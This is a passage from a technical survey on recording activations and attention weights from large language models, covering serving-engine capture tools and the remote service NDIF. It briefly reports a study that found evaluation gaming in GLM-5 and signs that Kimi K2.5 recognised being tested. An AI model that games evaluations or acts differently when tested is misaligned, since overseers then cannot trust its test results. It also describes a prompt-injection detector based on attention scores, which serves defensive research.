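A summary takes little storage, but the researcher has to choose it before the run. Column sums show how much attention a token received but not which tokens it came from, and finding that out later means running the model again. Zhang and colleagues argue that attention weights alone are a poor guide to a token's importance, because a token with a moderate weight can still change the output a lot if its value vector is unusual. A researcher can't identify such tokens from column sums, which include neither the value vectors nor the individual weights.

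Keeping the queries and keys avoids this problem. Researchers can use the same file to compute column sums, the entropy of one head or a few complete rows as they need them. Saving the values as well, which takes another 20 GiB for Llama 3.1 70B at full length, also lets them compute Zhang and colleagues' measure. However, a thousand texts of this length would need about 176 TiB for queries and keys but only 2.4 TiB for column sums, and every new question about the full matrices requires another pass, in which computation grows quadratically with text length.

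For a large collection, a researcher could save summaries of the attention weights for every text and keep the queries and keys for a small sample. If the summaries lead to an unexpected question, the researcher can recompute the sample's full weights and examine them. Approximate methods, which keep only the largest weights or blocks, reduce storage further but may leave out the ones that matter.

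## Capturing activations inside a serving engine

Recomputing attention weights requires saved queries and keys, but the largest open models normally run on serving engines, such as vLLM or SGLang, that make it hard to save activations. These engines run a model for many requests at high speed, and the features that make them fast also interfere with hooks. Several groups have built capture tools that work around these features, though most record only the residual stream and few can return attention weights.

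### Why researchers use the engine at all

The main reason to capture activations inside a serving engine is speed. Goodfire wanted activations for 3 billion tokens to train a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking. Tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a small model, but a large one represents more concepts and needs more data. Goodfire gives 100 tokens per second as an example of a naive speed, at which 3 billion tokens would take 347 days.

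Large models may also behave in ways that small ones don't. Read and colleagues (2026) found evaluation gaming in GLM-5, which has about 750 billion parameters, and signs that the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 recognised when someone was testing it. They did not find the same in smaller models, so studying what happens inside a model during this behaviour requires running a very large one.

Some applications need activations while the model is answering real users. One example is a probe, a small classifier that reads activations to flag things such as attempted misuse. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) cites Google's use of misuse probes in its Gemini service. A probe that needed a second, slower run of the model would be of little use there.

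The last argument for capturing activations inside the engine is that they come from the software under study. ProjectDMX's *Doing Internal-State Research on vLLM?* recommends capture inside vLLM partly because researchers don't have to rebuild the experiment in separate PyTorch code. In *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, Schmitt-Ulms warns that small mismatches between Hugging Face's activations and vLLM's can cause bugs when people train on one and deploy on the other.

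### Continuous batching and chunked prefill

Ordinary research code gives the model a batch of texts and keeps the batch together until every text is finished. A serving engine that uses continuous batching puts together a new batch for every forward pass, mixing new prompts with requests that are already generating text. The engine joins all the tokens into one table, with one row per token and no separate dimension for texts.

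Suppose requests A and B are new prompts of five and three tokens, and request C is already generating and adds one token. The model receives a table of nine rows, one per token. If none of the requests finishes, the next pass has three rows, one per request. A hook that saves both tables stores twelve vectors without recording which request each belongs to.

vLLM keeps the missing information in a separate structure. For the first pass it would have the row boundaries 0, 5, 8 and 9 and a list of the three request IDs. A capture tool has to read this structure at every pass and cut up the table accordingly.

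Chunked prefill adds a second complication. To limit memory use, the engine splits a long prompt into chunks and processes them in successive passes. With chunks of 4,096 tokens, a 10,000-token prompt arrives in three chunks, and the tool has to add 4,096 to the positions in the second and 8,192 to those in the third.

When a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, an engine with prefix caching reuses the stored keys and values and skips the computation for those tokens, so it produces no activations to capture for them. The system in *Language Model Security Modules* (2026), which blocks requests based on activations, avoids this problem by reading activations only at the prompt's last token, which vLLM always computes. A researcher who wants activations for every token has to turn prefix caching off or store the activations alongside the cached keys and values.

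### Tensor parallelism

When Llama 3 70B runs with tensor parallelism across eight GPUs, each GPU computes 3,584 of the 28,672 neurons in each MLP, so a hook on one GPU records only an eighth of them.

The residual stream is easier to record. After each attention block and each MLP, the GPUs normally add their partial results in an all-reduce, which leaves the complete sum on every GPU. A tool that records the stream after this step needs to save it from only one GPU, rather than saving identical copies from all eight.

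### CUDA graphs

The CPU normally launches each kernel separately. Each launch is short compared with the long kernels in prefill, but decode runs many short kernels, and the GPU may have to wait between them. Engines avoid these waits with CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of kernels so that the GPU can replay it without the CPU launching each one.

*Breaking the Ice* (2026) describes how vLLM makes these recordings when it starts. The engine runs the model on dummy input and records the kernels, once for each batch size it expects. The shapes and memory addresses are then fixed, so vLLM pads a smaller batch to the nearest recorded size. A PyTorch hook is Python code, and replay runs no Python, so the hook may run during the recording but will not run when real requests arrive.

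The simplest solution is to turn the graphs off. vLLM's debugging guide lists the `--enforce-eager` flag, which disables both CUDA graphs and compilation. "Eager" here means that Python launches the kernels one by one, not that the model uses eager attention. vLLM still uses fused attention kernels in this mode.

A second option is to record the model in segments and run ordinary code in between. vLLM's *CUDA Graphs* describes full and piecewise modes, and the engine can switch between them depending on the batch. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) describes a similar feature called a breakable graph. The gaps between segments slow the engine down. Blum and colleagues report that throughput fell by up to 39% when EasySteer, a tool for changing activations in vLLM, used these gaps for its more complex interventions.

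The third option is to make the capture a GPU operation. The recording can include a kernel that copies an activation from one fixed address to another, and every replay then repeats the copy. *Language Model Security Modules* takes this approach. Because vLLM caches compiled models, it could load one from an earlier start that lacks the capture code. To prevent this, the system adds its capture settings to the cache key. ProjectDMX's *DMI*, the repository of a capture library discussed below, includes instructions to turn the cache off.

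In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of capturing activations from Qwen3 1.7B in Hugging Face's library. Python callbacks slowed prefill by 21.6% and decode by 63.7%, while a GPU copy included in the recorded run slowed them by 1.4% and 5.1%.

### From a GPU buffer to disk: the Kimi K2 Thinking harvest

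Goodfire modified SGLang to record the residual stream of Kimi K2 Thinking, and two decisions kept the changes small. The engineers captured the stream just after the GPUs had merged their MLP outputs, so they never had to assemble a vector from eight partial ones. They also recorded only prefill, processing each finished text as a prompt even when it included answers the model had generated earlier. They therefore left out CUDA graphs, which mainly help decode.

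Copying each activation straight to the host would have made the GPUs wait for the transfer. Goodfire's code instead moves it in stages that run at their own speeds:

1. During the forward pass, the GPU copies the activation into a buffer in its own main memory. The program reserved this space in advance, so it loses no time allocating it.
2. The program adds a small record to a queue in CPU memory. The record has a reference to the buffer, information about which tokens the batch contains, and a CUDA event, a marker that signals when the copy in step 1 is complete.
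3. A separate CPU thread waits for that signal, then copies the activation to pinned host memory. The operating system can't move pinned memory to disk, so the GPU can transfer data to it directly while computing.
4. A writer thread cuts the batch into its separate texts, works out each token's position from the chunk offsets, and labels each piece with its text and position.
5. The same thread compresses the data and writes it to disk in large batches.

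The forward pass waits only for the first two steps. The later steps can fall behind for a while without slowing the model, as long as the buffers don't fill up.

A node with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second while recording. Ten nodes finished the 3 billion tokens in about six hours, and Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken close to a week. The run produced the 33 terabytes of compressed data mentioned earlier, or 11 kilobytes per token.

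Each node therefore wrote about 150 megabytes per second, a tiny fraction of the 64 gigabytes per second that one PCIe link can carry. The hard parts of recording one layer's residual stream were avoiding waits and keeping track of tokens. Moving the data also becomes hard when a researcher records many places in every layer.

The writer thread also depends on details that SGLang's developers could change. For example, the field for sequence lengths means something different in prefill than in decode, and code that confuses the two would attach activations to the wrong tokens.

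### vLLM-Lens

Goodfire had to change the engine's source code, but vLLM-Lens, a plugin the UK AI Security Institute released in 2026, works with an unmodified copy of vLLM. According to the package's description, Cooney's *vLLM-lens* (2026), a user adds an `output_residual_stream` argument to a request, with a list of layers, and the activations come back with the generated text. Users can choose different layers, or none, for other requests in the same batch.

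The plugin attaches PyTorch hooks to the model and uses vLLM's row boundaries to pick out each request's tokens. With tensor parallelism, it records on only one GPU. It then moves the activations to CPU memory and compresses them without loss. vLLM sometimes runs a few tokens past the end of an answer, so the plugin trims the surplus activations before returning the rest.

vLLM-Lens can also change the residual stream, and it supports models spread over several machines. In one test its developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 dialogues. Kimi K2.5 took 4 minutes and 26 seconds on 16 H100s, and GLM-5 took 5 minutes and 43 seconds on 20.

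In a speed comparison on a single GPU, each tool generated 1,000 completions with OPT-30B, an older Meta model with 30 billion parameters, and recorded one layer of the residual stream for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than plain Hugging Face code with hooks and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM without recording.

These figures imply that vLLM alone was roughly ten times faster than the Hugging Face code, so the speed advantage comes from the engine, and capture reduces it. Part of the 20% overhead may come from running without CUDA graphs, since the plugin relies on ordinary hooks.

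The vLLM-Lens plugin records only the residual stream. Recording anything else requires editing its source code, so Cooney recommends NNsight or TransformerLens to users who need more flexibility, though he expects coding agents to make such edits easily.

### vLLM's own extraction feature

vLLM has had a built-in way to save the residual stream, which it calls hidden states, since version 0.18.0. Its developers wanted it for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Some draft models take the large model's hidden states as input, so training them requires a large collection of these vectors.

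Schmitt-Ulms explains that vLLM could already pass hidden states to a draft model and move key-value caches elsewhere using code called a connector. The extraction feature combines the two by setting up a dummy draft model that only stores the hidden states it receives in its own cache. A connector then writes that cache to disk.

vLLM treats the hidden states like cached keys and values, so it handles memory, batching and prefix caching for them in the usual way. However, they take up space that the real cache could use. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B, four layers of the residual stream take 64 kibibytes per token, compared with 320 for the keys and values. Schmitt-Ulms gives the output size for Qwen3 8B as 268 megabytes for four layers and 8,000 tokens. That is too much to include in an ordinary response, so the response contains only a file path.

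The first version of vLLM's hidden state extraction saved only prompt tokens and made the engine wait during each write. The current guide, *Hidden State Extraction*, lists an option to include generated tokens and a pool of eight threads that write in the background. By May 2026, vLLM's library for training draft models had moved entirely to this feature, according to *Speculators v0.5.0* (Schmitt-Ulms, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

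Schmitt-Ulms lists chunked prefill among the features the design supports, but vLLM's guide says that it is incompatible and that users must turn it off. The example commands in an earlier version of the guide turned it off. The current ones omit that setting, so anyone who copies them should add it.

### vLLM Hook: queries and keys for chosen heads

IBM's vLLM Hook plugin runs three "workers" inside the engine (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *vLLM Hook v1*). One captures hidden states from the residual stream, one captures queries and keys, and one changes the residual stream. A separate program, the analyzer, uses the captured data, for instance to recompute attention weights with the method from the previous section.

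The user selects heads in a configuration file. The published example detects prompt injection, an attack in which text from a user or a website is meant to override the model's instructions. It lists 41 heads of IBM's Granite 3.1 8B and specifies only the last token's query. The analyzer recomputes one row of attention weights for each head, then divides the attention on the original instruction by the total attention on the instruction and the user's text. If the heads put 0.30 on the instruction and 0.10 on the user's text, the score is 0.75. A low score suggests that the user's text is drawing attention away from the instruction.

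This keeps the record very small, but someone has to find the important heads first. Ko and colleagues leave that step to separate research on the model, done outside vLLM, probably with the slower tools described earlier.

Version 1, from November 2026, makes capture part of the CUDA graphs by default. The previous version did not, and it was much slower than plain vLLM because every hook stopped the model until its data had reached the host. At one request per second, Yu and colleagues measured a median wait for the first token of 152 to 252 milliseconds, compared with 12 to 34 for plain vLLM. Those measurements don't apply to the current version, which Ko and colleagues say adds only a small overhead to decode.

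The repository for IBM's *vLLM.hook* compares the plugin with vLLM's built-in extraction. When recording all tokens, the plugin produced numerically equivalent hidden states without the extra GPU memory that built-in extraction uses, and the delay from recording only the last token did not grow with prompt length.

### DMI-Lib: almost every activation

DMI-Lib, from the University of Maryland, covers much more of the model. In vLLM it can record the residual stream, queries, keys, values, head results, MLP inputs and outputs, and the scores for the next token, during both prefill and decode. It also works with Hugging Face's library. As of July 2026 it supported only the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 model families, and its developers described it as a research preview.

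A user inserts a hook point into the model's code with two lines of Python. When execution reaches that point, a custom GPU operation copies the activation into a ring buffer, a fixed block of GPU memory that the program fills and then reuses from the start. The copy is part of the CUDA graph. A second, much smaller ring buffer signals to the CPU that new data is ready and records its location.

Goodfire's code could attach information about the tokens to each activation as it captured it, because Python was running then. DMI-Lib can't do this during a replay, so it prepares a list of this information before each forward pass, when the requests in the batch and the order in which the hook points will fire are already known. After the activations reach the host, DMI-Lib matches each one with the next entry in the list.

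With tensor parallelism, each GPU records its part of an activation in its own buffers. DMI-Lib labels each piece with the GPU's number, and the researcher joins the pieces later. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another system that captures activations under tensor parallelism, but it captures only the outputs of attention, the MLP and the whole layer.

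Yu and colleagues tested DMI-Lib on an H100 with three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. With seven hook points per layer (224 to 280 in total), runs with DMI-Lib took 0.4 to 6.8% longer than runs with plain Hugging Face code. PyTorch hooks at the same places added 34 to 60%. With vLLM and requests arriving at random, DMI-Lib increased the time per generated token by less than 10% at up to 16 requests per second.

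The buffers take memory that the engine could otherwise use for requests. With compiled code, a 2-gigabyte ring buffer reduced the largest batch for Qwen3 14B from 124 texts to 116.

### When the data outruns the link

The low overheads depend on how fast the model produces activations, and prefill produces them much faster than decode. In the tests with seven hook points per layer, the average answer was longer than the average prompt, so most tokens came from decode. In a prefill-only test, even a small set of hook points added 13 to 32% overhead.

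Yu and colleagues then turned on all 325 hook points, including those for attention weights, which required switching to unfused attention. The run took 575 to 726% longer than without recording, compared with 807% longer using PyTorch hooks. The attention weights are probably the largest part of this load.

The model can't run faster than its data leaves the GPU for long. While the ring buffer has free space, copying continues in the background, but once it is full the GPU must either wait or overwrite data that no one has saved. A larger buffer only postpones that moment. DMI-Lib gives the user three ways to respond:

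- **Fewer hook points.** The user turns some off before the run, and DMI-Lib then leaves their copy operations out of the CUDA graph. As Yu and colleagues varied the number of active points in one test, the overhead ranged from 0.4 to 16.9%, compared with 28 to 300% for PyTorch hooks.
- **Completeness.** This is the default. DMI-Lib records everything from the active points and makes the model wait when the buffer is nearly full.
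- **Best effort.** DMI-Lib stops recording some requests so that the model doesn't have to wait.

Under the best-effort policy, a program on the CPU checks the buffer before each forward pass and writes a list of the requests to record. The copy operation reads this list on the GPU and copies only those requests' rows. Since only the contents of the list change, the engine can keep using the same CUDA graph. Requests that DMI-Lib no longer records still get their answers.

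In the overload test, this cut the added time from 692% to 55.8% of the normal run time. The improvement came entirely from leaving requests out of the record, and the link carried data no faster than before.

Users can choose which requests DMI-Lib drops. One rule drops the newest requests first because older ones are closer to finishing and will give complete records sooner. Another keeps requests that match a pattern, such as prompts with a certain beginning, and drops others first. Neither rule produces a random sample. Under the first rule, requests that arrive during busy periods are more likely to be missing, so the remaining ones may not be typical of all traffic.

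### Why the speed comparisons disagree

NNsight appears in three of these speed tests, with very different results.

| Test by | Software under NNsight | Task | Result for NNsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens's developers | vLLM | Record one layer of OPT-30B | 10.6 times slower than vLLM-Lens |
| Yu and colleagues | Hugging Face | Record every layer of models with 4 to 14 billion parameters | 39% or 62% slower on average than plain Hugging Face code |
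| Blum and colleagues | Code without CUDA graphs | Change one layer of Llama 3.1 8B | 154% more time per token than plain vLLM |

The main difference between the two measurements of NNsight's overhead is the baseline. Yu and colleagues compared NNsight with Hugging Face code, which is already slow, and found an average overhead of 39% when they recorded one place per layer and 62% when they recorded seven. Blum and colleagues compared it with plain vLLM, so their figure also includes the speed lost by running NNsight without CUDA graphs.

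The vLLM-Lens test used NNsight's version for vLLM, which should have been fast but was slower than Hugging Face code without NNsight. This suggests a fault in that version. The vLLM-Lens developers thought most of the gap came from a known problem that NNsight's team was already fixing. In a provisional test of the corrected code, NNsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four, so the 10.6 figure is a poor guide to later versions.

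All of these teams tested their own tools against other people's. The vLLM-Lens developers say they tuned their plugin on the same cluster they used for the benchmark. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, which comes from DMI-Lib's developers, reports that DMI-Lib reduced prefill speed by 2.7% for Qwen3 4B with batches of 32, while vLLM's extraction feature reduced it by 41.7%, although DMI-Lib recorded about 13 times as much data per token. With single requests, the reductions were much closer, at 14.0% and 20.4%. The test excluded the time needed to save the data, which matters more for DMI-Lib because it records more.

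The large differences between tools are probably reliable, such as the one between recording inside a CUDA graph and calling Python at every layer. Differences of a few percent could easily reverse with another model, GPU or text length.

### What the engine tools can't easily record

Most of these tools do not capture attention weights. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* says that neither DMI-Lib nor vLLM's extraction feature can capture them while the engine uses fused attention.

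| Tool | Activations it can record | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's SGLang | Residual stream | No |
| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | No |
| vLLM's extraction feature | Residual stream | No |
| vLLM Hook | Residual stream, queries, keys | Recomputed afterwards for chosen heads |
| DMI-Lib | Most activations | Only with unfused attention |
| OrigaMI | Eight places in each layer | Those above a threshold |

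OrigaMI, a prototype from the Technion in Israel, compiles the user's analysis code into vLLM's CUDA graphs. It reduced throughput by an average of 1.8% across nine test applications. Users can switch an analysis on or off in microseconds while the engine is running. Without OrigaMI, changing code inside a CUDA graph means restarting vLLM, which took 28 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B and a minute for larger models such as Qwen3 32B.

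To capture attention weights, OrigaMI replaces the fused kernel with a modified one called FlashInspect, which keeps only weights above a user-set threshold. The kernel has a row's final sum only after the last block, so it can't immediately determine which weights will pass. But each token's share can only shrink as more tokens add to the sum, so a share that is already below the threshold will stay below it.

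The earlier row has scores 1, 3, 2 and 5. With blocks of two and a threshold of 0.1, the shares in the first block are 0.12 and 0.88, so the kernel keeps both tokens. In the second block, the shares are 0.04 and 0.83, so it keeps only the fourth token. When the row is complete, a second kernel computes the final weights of the three candidates as 0.015, 0.1125 and 0.83, and discards the first.

The weights in a row sum to 1, so at most ten of them can reach 0.1. For Llama 3.1 70B and 131,072 tokens, this limits the record to 50 GiB at eight bytes per entry, compared with 160 TiB for the full matrices. The temporary list of candidates can be longer, and Blum and colleagues reserve 16 times as much space for it. If the list still overflows, the kernel marks the output as incomplete, but this never happened in their experiments.

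In tests on Llama 3.1 8B with prompts of 16,000 tokens and answers of 2,000, FlashInspect increased the time per token by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for recomputing the scores. So a serving engine can return some attention weights with a modest slowdown, but only those above a threshold. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 50 tokens, each gets a weight of 0.02, and a threshold of 0.1 excludes them all.

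## Running experiments on a shared remote copy of the model

The capture tools for serving engines are of little use to researchers who can't run the model. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, which is more memory than ten H100s have and more than many research groups can reserve for one experiment. These researchers can instead send their experiment to a machine that already runs the model and get back only the results.

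Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, looked for evidence that size keeps researchers away from the largest models. They collected 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the citations of an earlier survey and noted the largest model in each. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. In 2024, the median newly released open model had 10.3 times as many parameters as the median model in the papers, compared with 2.7 times in 2019 and 2020. The ratio did not grow steadily, reaching 67.7 in one of the years between. Researchers may also choose small models for speed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many lack the means to study bigger ones.

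### Garcon, an early system inside Anthropic

Anthropic built a system of this kind for its own staff. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a server that loads a model onto as many GPUs as it needs and waits for requests. A researcher connects from a notebook and attaches functions to named points in the model. When the model reaches one of these points, the server runs the attached function, which can save the tensor, replace it or save something computed from it. Each GPU has its own process. One process receives the request and passes it to the others, and they all carry it out in step.

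Garcon records only what the researcher requests, and it can keep a running result on the server. Elhage and colleagues used this to find the tokens that activate each MLP neuron most strongly. Their function kept the ten highest activations per neuron and updated the list as potentially millions of texts passed through the model.

A model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B has 2.3 million neurons. If each neuron had a list of ten entries, and each entry took 12 bytes (a value and the token's location), the lists would take about 275 megabytes, however many texts the model read. A full record of the neurons' activations would reach that size after 60 tokens.

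By the end of 2021, Anthropic's researchers used Garcon for essentially all their interpretability work. They used it even for models small enough to run in a notebook, because keeping a server running saved the time needed to load a model. Garcon's interface was also a major inspiration for the core features of TransformerLens.

Garcon, however, accepts any Python code, so anyone who can connect can do whatever the server can do. Elhage and colleagues note that several people may share a server and that the server keeps their recordings separate. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider such sharing unsafe and say that each user needs a separate copy of the model. Coworkers at one company can probably trust each other with a shared server, but strangers using a public service can't.

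### NNsight's original design: the intervention graph

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wanted their library, NNsight, to let strangers share a model. In its original design, the user's code produces a description of the experiment, called an intervention graph, which a server can check before running the experiment.

One of their examples changes three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. When the experiment sets them to 10 on the last token of "The truth is the", the model continues with "lie". The experiment runs as follows:

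1. NNsight loads an empty version of the model on the researcher's computer. It has the names and shapes of all the parts but no parameters.
2. The researcher writes Python code inside a `trace` block. When the code refers to the neurons, it gets a placeholder, since the model hasn't run yet.
3. Each operation on a placeholder adds a node to the intervention graph. In this example, the nodes select the three neurons, set them to 10, fetch the model's output and save it.
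4. At the end of the block, NNsight either runs the graph on a local model or converts it to JSON, a text format, and sends it to a server.
5. The software that runs the model attaches hooks to the parts the graph mentions. When the model reaches layer 16, a hook runs the nodes that depend on it and returns the changed neurons to the model, which continues from there.
6. NNsight deletes each value once no remaining node needs it. The `save` command prevents this, and after the run the researcher receives the saved values and nothing else.

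The paper treats the model as a graph too, with a set V of values and a set A of operations. The experiment adds its own values V′ and operations A′, and connects to the model through two sets of edges:

$$G\subseteq V\times A'\ \text{ (getters)},\qquad S\subseteq V'\times A\ \text{ (setters)}$$

A getter carries a value from the model into the experiment, and a setter carries a value back. The combined graph of the model and the experiment must not contain a loop, so an experiment can use the output of layer 10 to change layer 40. Using the output of layer 40 to change layer 10 takes two runs, because layer 40 already depends on layer 10.

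### Current versions: real tensors and access inside modules

Since version 0.5, NNsight has copied the block's source code and run it in a separate thread, according to its guide. When the code accesses a layer's output, the thread pauses until the model reaches that layer, then receives the real tensor. An ordinary `if` statement can therefore check an activation and change a later layer only when the value is high. Earlier versions used placeholders and needed special functions for this, because there was no value to check while the code was building the graph.

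The new design requires code to access layers in the order they run, because the output of layer 2 is no longer available once the thread has waited for layer 5. For remote runs, NNsight now sends Python source code instead of compiled code, so the researcher and the server can use different Python versions.

In current versions, the user can reach operations inside a module through a feature called `.source`. It rewrites the module's `forward` function so that the user can read or change the input and output of each call inside it. Printing `.source` lists these calls by name. In GPT-2's attention module, one of them takes the queries, keys and values and returns the head outputs and the attention weights.

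The guide's example for extracting attention weights mistakenly saves the module's first result, but the guide's own listing of the module's code shows that the weights are the second. A user who copies the example may therefore save head outputs labeled as attention weights without getting an error. The second result can also be empty when the module uses a fused kernel.

### An example: one average vector from layer 40

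Suppose a researcher wants the average residual stream after layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B for a 1,000-token text. The code reads the output of layer 40, averages it over the tokens and saves the result. Adding `remote=True` to the `trace` command sends the code and the text to the server.

When the model reaches layer 40, the code receives a 16.4-megabyte table of 1,000 rows and 8,192 columns. It averages each column, and the model continues with the original table. Only the average, a 16-kilobyte vector, goes back to the researcher. The code can also stop the run after this layer, which saves about half the computation.

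Saving the whole table and averaging it on a laptop would give the same result, but the download would be a thousand times larger. Another mistake is to create a list before the block and add the vector to it inside the block. The server changes its own copy of the list, so the laptop's copy stays empty. The guide recommends creating and saving the list inside the block. If a batch contains texts of different lengths, the code also has to leave out the padding tokens added to the shorter ones.

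### NDIF: one loaded model for many users

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a public service that runs NNsight experiments. Northeastern University developed it in partnership with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. NDIF keeps a selection of models loaded, with one shared copy of each.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe how NDIF handles a request. A web server queues the request and forwards it to the right model. NDIF splits very large models across GPUs with tensor parallelism, and a head process distributes the experiment to the processes that hold the other parts. When the experiment asks for a split activation, NDIF gathers the pieces into a complete tensor, lets the experiment read or change it, and splits the result again. Unlike DMI-Lib's users, NDIF's users don't have to join the pieces themselves. When the experiment finishes, the head process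 stores the saved values and notifies the researcher's computer, which downloads them.

Because everyone uses the same parameters, one user's experiment could spoil another's. The design in the paper prevents this by denying direct access to the parameters and allowing only operations on a fixed list. Users can still imitate a parameter change by changing the activations it would affect. The server can easily enforce the operation list on a graph, because each node is labeled with its operation. Ordinary source code is generally harder to restrict, so moving away from graphs makes it harder for the server to isolate experiments.

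Requests for the same model run one at a time. The developers planned to combine several users' texts into one batch and limit each experiment to its own rows, but had not done so when they wrote the paper.

A feature called a session puts several runs into one request, so the researcher waits in the queue only once. In the guide's example, the first run reads the layer 5 activation vector at the end of "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of". A later run inserts that vector into "Shaquille O'Neal plays the sport of". The vector stays on the server, and the researcher downloads only the predicted tokens.

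### How fast remote experiments are

In a 2025 paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences from a standard test in which the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. They ran it on a machine with four H100s reserved for one user, where NNsight was about as fast as other libraries, and again through NDIF on the same kind of hardware. Each figure is the average time in seconds over 128 measurements.

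| Model | Loading, reserved machine | Loading, NDIF | Patching, reserved machine | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.87 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| OPT 66B | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.99 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

NDIF saves loading time because its models are already in memory. Patching was 0.3 to 0.9 seconds slower through NDIF for every model, mostly because of communication time. A single experiment on Llama 3.1 70B took 3 seconds in total through NDIF instead of 46. Someone with a reserved machine who keeps the model loaded would make up the difference after a little over a hundred runs. NDIF therefore mainly helps people who don't have such a machine, or who run a few experiments at a time on many models.

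The paper also compares NDIF with Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each hold some of a model's layers. Petals leaves the experiment's code on the user's computer, so to patch an activation, the user has to download it, change it and upload it before the model can continue. The test ran private copies of both systems on one GPU, with a connection of about 60 megabytes per second. The two systems were about equally fast at ordinary processing, but NDIF was significantly faster at patching because the activations stayed on the server. The comparison comes from NDIF's developers, who note that Petals was meant mainly for ordinary processing.

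In a load test, between 1 and 100 simulated users sent requests to Llama 3.1 8B on a single GPU. Each request had a prompt of up to 24 tokens and saved the output of one random layer. The median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, as expected from a queue, and response times became less predictable. A user queued behind 99 ten-second experiments would wait more than 16 minutes. The test didn't measure performance on long texts.

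### The service in late 2026

NDIF is open and free to use. A browser application called Workbench lets people run experiments without writing code. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, NDIF runs on H200 and A40 GPU nodes of the Delta supercomputer in Illinois, and its computing resources are for educational and research users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Anyone in any country can use the NNsight library on their own hardware.

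NDIF's *NNsight* names several sizes of Llama 3.1 (2024) and the DeepSeek-R1 models (January 2025), and a status page has the full list of available models. Researchers who want to study the behaviour that Read and colleagues found in GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 need to check whether NDIF offers a model of that generation.

NDIF's main funder is the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which provided $9 million according to Granted AI, a website that lists research grants. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that NDIF also uses a national programme that gives researchers access to AI computing. The paper also acknowledges support from the foundation Open Philanthropy.

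Dumas, who later wrote nnterp, was one of NDIF's early research users. ARENA, a training programme in AI safety, has a tutorial on NNsight, the service's software. lmprobe, a library for training probes, can run them through NDIF, though according to its *Remote Execution*, the developers have not fully tested this. The developers of pyvene, another library for changing activations, began connecting it to NDIF, and pyvene's *NDIF Integration* lists the work as under construction.

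### Why the download favours summaries

With a remote model, the internet connection replaces the PCIe link as the bottleneck. The table shows what a researcher would download from Llama 3.1 70B for 1,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each, at two bytes per number. The times assume 60 megabytes per second, the rate in the Petals test.

| Returned to the researcher | Size | Download time |
|---|---|---|
| All attention matrices | 10.2 TB | 47 hours |
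| Residual stream, all 80 layers | 1.3 TB | 6 hours |
| Residual stream, layer 40 only | 16.4 GB | 4.6 minutes |
| One average vector per text and layer | 1.3 GB | 22 seconds |
| One average vector per text, layer 40 only | 16.4 MB | 0.3 seconds |

The residual stream for all layers takes up 1,000 texts × 1,000 tokens × 80 layers × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes, or about 1.3 TB. Averaging over the tokens in each text reduces this to about 1.3 GB. Eight H100s at half their peak speed could process these million tokens in about 35 seconds, by the estimate used earlier. Downloading the complete residual stream would take about 600 times as long as computing it, but downloading the averages for every layer would take less time than the computation.

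A wrong choice of summary is easier to correct with a shared remote model than with stored recordings. If the averages from layer 40 look odd, researchers can send a second request for every token's vector in a few of the texts.

Some projects need the individual activations, for example to train a probe. The paper includes code that runs such a training loop on the server, where the activations are, and returns only the trained parameters. A yes-or-no probe on the residual stream of Llama 3.1 70B has about 8,000 parameters. Training a sparse autoencoder can take billions of tokens and would occupy a shared model for hours, so projects of that size still need their own copy.

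### What researchers give up

Relying on one service is risky because NDIF can remove a model, change its settings or lose its funding, and nobody could then repeat an earlier experiment there. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues have published the server's code, and a user can run the same experiment elsewhere by removing the `remote=True` option. This protects the scientific record because a laboratory with enough GPUs can check the result, but researchers who came to NDIF because they had no GPUs benefit much less.

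NDIF also offers only open-weight models, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call a key limitation. They argue that companies could run the same system for their closed models without revealing the parameters, but this would take more than blocking direct access to them. If a user sets one MLP neuron to 1 and all the others to 0, the MLP's output is exactly that neuron's column of the last matrix. In a model like Llama 3.1 70B, repeating this for all 28,672 neurons in the MLP would reveal the whole matrix. A company would have to limit which activations users can change and how much they can download, which would also rule out some legitimate experiments.

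Remote experiments are harder to debug than local ones. In the original design, an error could appear on the server long after the line that caused it. NNsight can now test the code on "fake" tensors, which have shapes but no contents, and it rewrites error messages to point to the line in the user's code. Text printed by remote code comes back as a log. Users can develop an experiment with GPT-2 on a laptop before running it remotely on a larger model.

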